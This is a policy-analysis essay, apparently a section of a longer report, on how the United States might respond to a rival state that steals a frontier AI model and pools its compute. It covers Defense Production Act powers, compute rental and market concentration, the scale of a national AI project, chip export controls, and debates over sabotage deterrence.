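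A stolen model could also supply some of the expertise that past programmes had to recruit. The Soviet Union had its own physicists, CXMT hired Samsung's engineers and the Shenzhen laboratory relied on ASML veterans, because drawings and parts are of little use without people who understand them. A model good enough to do AI research could help engineers move it to new chips and work out how its makers had trained it. The earlier thefts offer no precedent for that. Officials would still have to trust the model's answers, and Beria's reaction to the British report suggests they might suspect a trap.

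## How the United States could respond to a pooled rival

Pooling helps a country that has stolen a model only while the victim country's chips stay divided among competing companies. Under the median estimate of smuggled chips, a pooled Chinese project would have had 77% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but only 22% of the combined compute of the five American developers with the most. The US government could try to pool those developers' chips by law, or one or two companies could gather them by outspending the rest. The government could also leave American industry alone and try to shrink the rival project.

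### Consolidation in *AI 2027*

In August 2027 of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the White House prepares for the possibility that China will threaten OpenBrain's lead. Its plan relies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President direct private industry to put national defence orders first. The government would take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has 10%, so OpenBrain would have five times as much compute as DeepCent instead of twice as much.

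The President carries out a milder version in one of the endings. As quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the President uses the Act to "effectively shut down" the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The owners are paid, and OpenBrain remains a company. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, one of the scenario's co-authors writes that the team does not expect the government to fully nationalise AI companies.

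A merger of the real developers would have had a similar effect at the end of 2025. Together they had 6.13 million H100e. If combining different chips and sites reduced their speed by a fifth, as assumed earlier for China, they would have had the equivalent of 4.9 million, and the Chinese project's 1.34 million would have been 27% of that. With equal research labour and an elasticity of substitution of 1, the Chinese project would have done research 52% as fast as the merged American developers, compared with 88% as fast as OpenAI alone.

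The American chips would also take time to combine. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and Google designs its own chips. The favoured developer would have to adapt its software to unfamiliar hardware, as a thief would have to do for Huawei's chips, though it could ask its former competitors' engineers for help.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

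*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the two main powers in the relevant part of the Act. The first lets the government require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The second lets the President compel companies to accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the President thinks necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites.

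Taking ownership of a data centre would be hard to justify under either power. The original Act let the President requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. In 1952 the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, a case discussed in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*.

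An order to allocate computing time would have a stronger legal basis. Rozenshtein, analysing a demand that Anthropic supply its models without its usual restrictions, argues that the government's case weakens as it moves from redirecting an existing product to demanding a new one. Cloud companies already sell computing time, so an order to sell it to OpenAI instead of Anthropic would redirect an existing service. Google and Meta could object more strongly to an order covering chips they use only for their own work.

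The government would face other legal obstacles. Courts have grown sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous laws, and the Supreme Court recently used that reasoning against the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably meet the scarcity test, but it would be much harder to show that national defence requires most of them to be in one company's hands.

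Some lawyers and analysts object to far smaller uses of the Defense Production Act. President Biden used the Act only to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, called that a significant overreach. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* notes that some people see the law as a way to "nationalize" industry, but also describes a "friendly" use during the pandemic, when officials worked with companies to determine what the government needed.

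The government nearly tested this in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Lawfare, by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk instead. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren said using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

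No court ruled on the threat, so the allocation power remains untested on AI. Rozenshtein expects a company that received a formal order to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. A judge can do so within days. A company that wanted to keep its data centres could therefore delay a transfer. Even a month's delay could matter, because in *AI 2027* a month in the summer of 2027 brings as much algorithmic progress as a year or two at the ordinary pace. But a threat can work without a court case, because executives who expected to lose their chips might prefer to negotiate a sale.

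The Act may lapse. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that it was due to expire in December 2026. It has lapsed before, most recently for about two months in late 2025. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend it to 2031. The bill would limit the priority and allocation powers to declared emergencies and disasters, but the theft of a frontier model would give a President good grounds to declare an emergency.

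The government could also rent the compute. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100e at xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another site, or at most $50,000 per H100e a year. At that price, renting the 4.4 million H100e that OpenAI's four largest competitors had at the end of 2025 would cost up to $220 billion a year. Combined with the power to put government orders first, that budget might give one developer most of the available computing time without forcing companies to hand over property.

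### What Washington has done so far

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI as capable as people at every mental task. Congress would fund long contracts with AI and cloud companies, and the defence secretary would give the project a DX rating, the highest priority for government orders. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* explains that the rating would have put the government first in line for chips and computing time but would not have allowed it to seize either. The newsletter also complains that the commission's report, at nearly 800 pages, gave no justification for this recommendation, its first.

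A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the scientific programme that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. It pools only computers and data that the government already owns. AI companies take part as suppliers and partners but still compete with one another.

Other policy has tended to spread compute more widely. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) supports creating a financial market for computing time, like those for other commodities, and giving more researchers access to companies' machines. The White House's fact sheet on a June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists earlier steps to remove rules on the AI industry.

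The government has intervened more forcefully in model releases. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing, although the June order described its framework as voluntary.

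These measures determined who could use a model but did not reallocate any chips. They could even help a developer's research for a while, because the developer could use the machines that would otherwise serve customers. However, it would also lose revenue it needs to buy new ones. Restricting release also prevents a rival from distilling the model, which gives the rival more reason to steal it.

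The main bills before Congress also concentrate on release and safety. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law. Having officials already inside every leading company would make a later merger easier to organise. But these bills are meant to restrain the companies, and a limit on capabilities could slow the American leader while the rival that stole its model kept going.

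### Concentration through the market

American compute is becoming more concentrated without any government order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that both were growing faster than the industry. It illustrates the trend with a hypothetical: if two companies with a combined 20% quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

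OpenAI alone had 10–15% of operating compute. At the same rates, it would reach 20%, the share that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain in August 2027, between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2028. It would take four to six years to reach the 50% that the government's plan gives OpenBrain at once. The market could therefore produce a leader with the 20% share that the scenario assumes, but probably not one with 50% in time for a race in 2027 or 2028.

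Growth in the leading companies' compute may also slow. AI companies and their suppliers were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres in 2026. Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would then require spending to more than double annually.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows how quickly one company can gain the use of another's chips when both want a deal. Based on end-of-2025 figures, the 300,000 H100e would raise Anthropic's compute by a quarter and cut xAI's by about half. xAI was also planning to expand its newer site to 1.4 million H100e, so the rental did not stop it from competing. Still, a competitor with more chips than it can use profitably has a reason to rent them to the leader, and more competitors may have such a surplus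 if the leader's models pull further ahead.

CNAS (2026) finds meaningful concentration in both AI infrastructure and models, and says that financing deals in which the same few companies invest in and buy from one another may increase it. Antitrust law could slow this concentration, but a government worried about a pooled rival might decide not to enforce the law. That would be a less visible way to consolidate the industry than using any power in the Defense Production Act.

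### How large an American project could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that a national project could support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-4 took and 500 times as much as the largest run known when they wrote, in July 2025. They assume the project has ample political support and controls most of the country's AI compute.

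There are two ways to estimate how much compute a US project could use in a 100-day training run. The first is based on the Apollo programme, which at its peak took about 0.8% of US economic output, equivalent to $244 billion a year. Three years of such spending would pay for a run of 1.2e29 FLOP if chip performance per dollar improved by 30% a year. The second extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3e29 FLOP over 100 days.

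Newer figures suggest the estimated number of chips is conservative. Companies had bought about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce another 23 million in 2026. If the United States keeps the 72% share that customs records imply, it will have bought about 31 million by the end of 2026, a year ahead of the estimate, though some will not yet be installed.

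Berg and Ho's electricity estimate looks too low. They calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, which new gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute at the end of 2025, the same computing power would need about 29 gigawatts. If chips became 40% more efficient each year for two more years, as Berg and Ho assume, the project would still need about 15 gigawatts. Part of the gap may come from their 40% utilisation rate, since a chip doing 40% of its rated work usually draws far more than 40% of its maximum power. A project spread over many sites could manage 15 gigawatts more easily than a single campus.

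A 100-day run on every chip would also leave no compute for experiments or automated researchers. OpenAI used 9.6% of its research and development compute for final training runs. If the national project used the same share over a year, final training would get the equivalent of 35 days on all its chips, enough for a run of about 7e28 FLOP. Berg and Ho acknowledge that trial runs take time that more spending cannot recover, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

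Most of the benefit comes from new spending and new chips, but Berg and Ho estimate that merging existing resources alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. The gain shrinks as the market concentrates, because a leader that already has 20% of the world's compute can grow only two and a half times by reaching 50%.

### Whether one American project would be wise

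A single American project would have more compute for each experiment, and its researchers would no longer duplicate each other's secret work. Security staff would have one organisation to protect. The project would also have less reason to rush for fear of an American competitor, and a larger lead over China would give it time to test its models. In *AI 2027*, the United States merges its compute partly to gain that time after OpenBrain returns to a safer but weaker model.

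The newsletter Hyperdimensional doubts that US officials could run a pooled project well. American developers use different methods, and somebody would have to choose among them. Many of their researchers are not US citizens and might lose access to the work. It also quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could centralise its chips and build the necessary power supply faster than the United States. If he was right, China would have an advantage in speed in a contest between two state projects, although the United States would start with several times as many chips.

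In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively argued against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Several competing developers can check one another, and customers and governments can switch suppliers if one behaves badly. Whoever controlled a single project would face far weaker checks at a time when AI could replace many of the people whose cooperation leaders normally need.

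They found the effect on security less clear. One project could concentrate its defences, but a rival would have more reason to attack it and might do so sooner. A thief would find the best techniques of several companies in one place, and the stolen model would probably be better than any of them could have built alone. The government could instead impose strict security on each company, which would protect the weights without merging the developers, but would mean guarding several sites.

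Their analysis also raises the possibility that an American project would prompt a Chinese one. This could matter a lot, because a Chinese company like DeepSeek working alone has about 1% of world compute in *AI 2027*, and a pooled project would have more.

| American leader's compute compared with China's | China divided | China pooled |
|---|---|---|
| United States divided | 20 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
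| United States consolidated | 50 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If China is going to pool its compute anyway, American consolidation improves the US advantage from 2:1 to 5:1. If China would otherwise have stayed divided and pools only in response, the advantage falls from 20:1 to 5:1. This is a reason to wait until China pools, as the White House does in the scenario. But a dispersed Chinese project might run for months before anyone noticed, and the American merger would then take months more.

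### Reducing the rival's compute

Tighter chip controls mainly limit future supply. If ten Chinese customers each bought their full allowance of Nvidia H200s, they would add 0.54 million H100e to a pooled project's 1.34 million, on the terms used earlier, a 40% increase. Washington could prevent that by withdrawing its approval, but it could not take back chips already in China. Controls imposed after a theft would therefore help much less in the first few months than controls imposed before it. In *AI 2027*, the White House strengthens chip controls only in August 2027, six months after the theft.

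Enforcement matters as much as the rules. In November 2026, shortly after news that Nvidia processors had reached China despite a ban, President Trump said that the most advanced AI must stay in American hands (Rainey 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*). The median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's domestic stock.

Washington could cut off rented compute faster, because the chips are in other countries and often belong to American companies. Chinese companies rent perhaps a million H100 equivalents abroad, and if they lost access to them, they would have fewer chips at home to spare for a pooled project.

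Current US law does not cover remote access, so the government would need a new law or the cooperation of the cloud companies. In the same November speech, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries (ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*, 2026). Such a tax could discourage projects like Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia, but Trump gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff.

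A blunt tax would also hit data centres that serve allies. CNAS argues that the United States has to balance keeping most advanced compute at home against encouraging other countries to build on American infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants democracies to form partnerships that cover the whole AI supply chain. Governments that host rented chips could then help enforce limits on them, but would have less reason to if they had lost American investment.

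The United States would also need compute to defend itself against the stolen model, which might be very good at hacking. OpenAI argues in a letter on compute strategy that defenders need secure machines as well as the strongest models. Those machines would come from the national supply of compute, so a theft could leave somewhat less for American research.

Sabotage is the most dangerous response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on it and describes a balance they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The paper argues that any state that seems close to dominating the others through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, first covertly and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres, so each government would hold back. It also argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI, because China could see it coming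 and would have strong reasons to disrupt it.

Jason Ross Arnold replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may not be able to see a rival's progress well enough. They could miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. A pooled project at one enormous site would be fairly easy to find, but satellites cannot show how capable its models are.

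An attack would also destroy machines but not the stolen weights, because the thief could copy them to other sites beforehand. It might delay the project only until the work could move to other chips, and the attacker would risk war with a nuclear power. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres but treats it as a last resort, and OpenBrain's executives consider sabotage on that scale extreme and unlikely.

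The threat of an attack could still change how China pools its compute. A government that feared one would have good reason to leave its chips at many sites, even though that would make a large training run harder. Spreading out the chips would also make the project harder for the United States to find.
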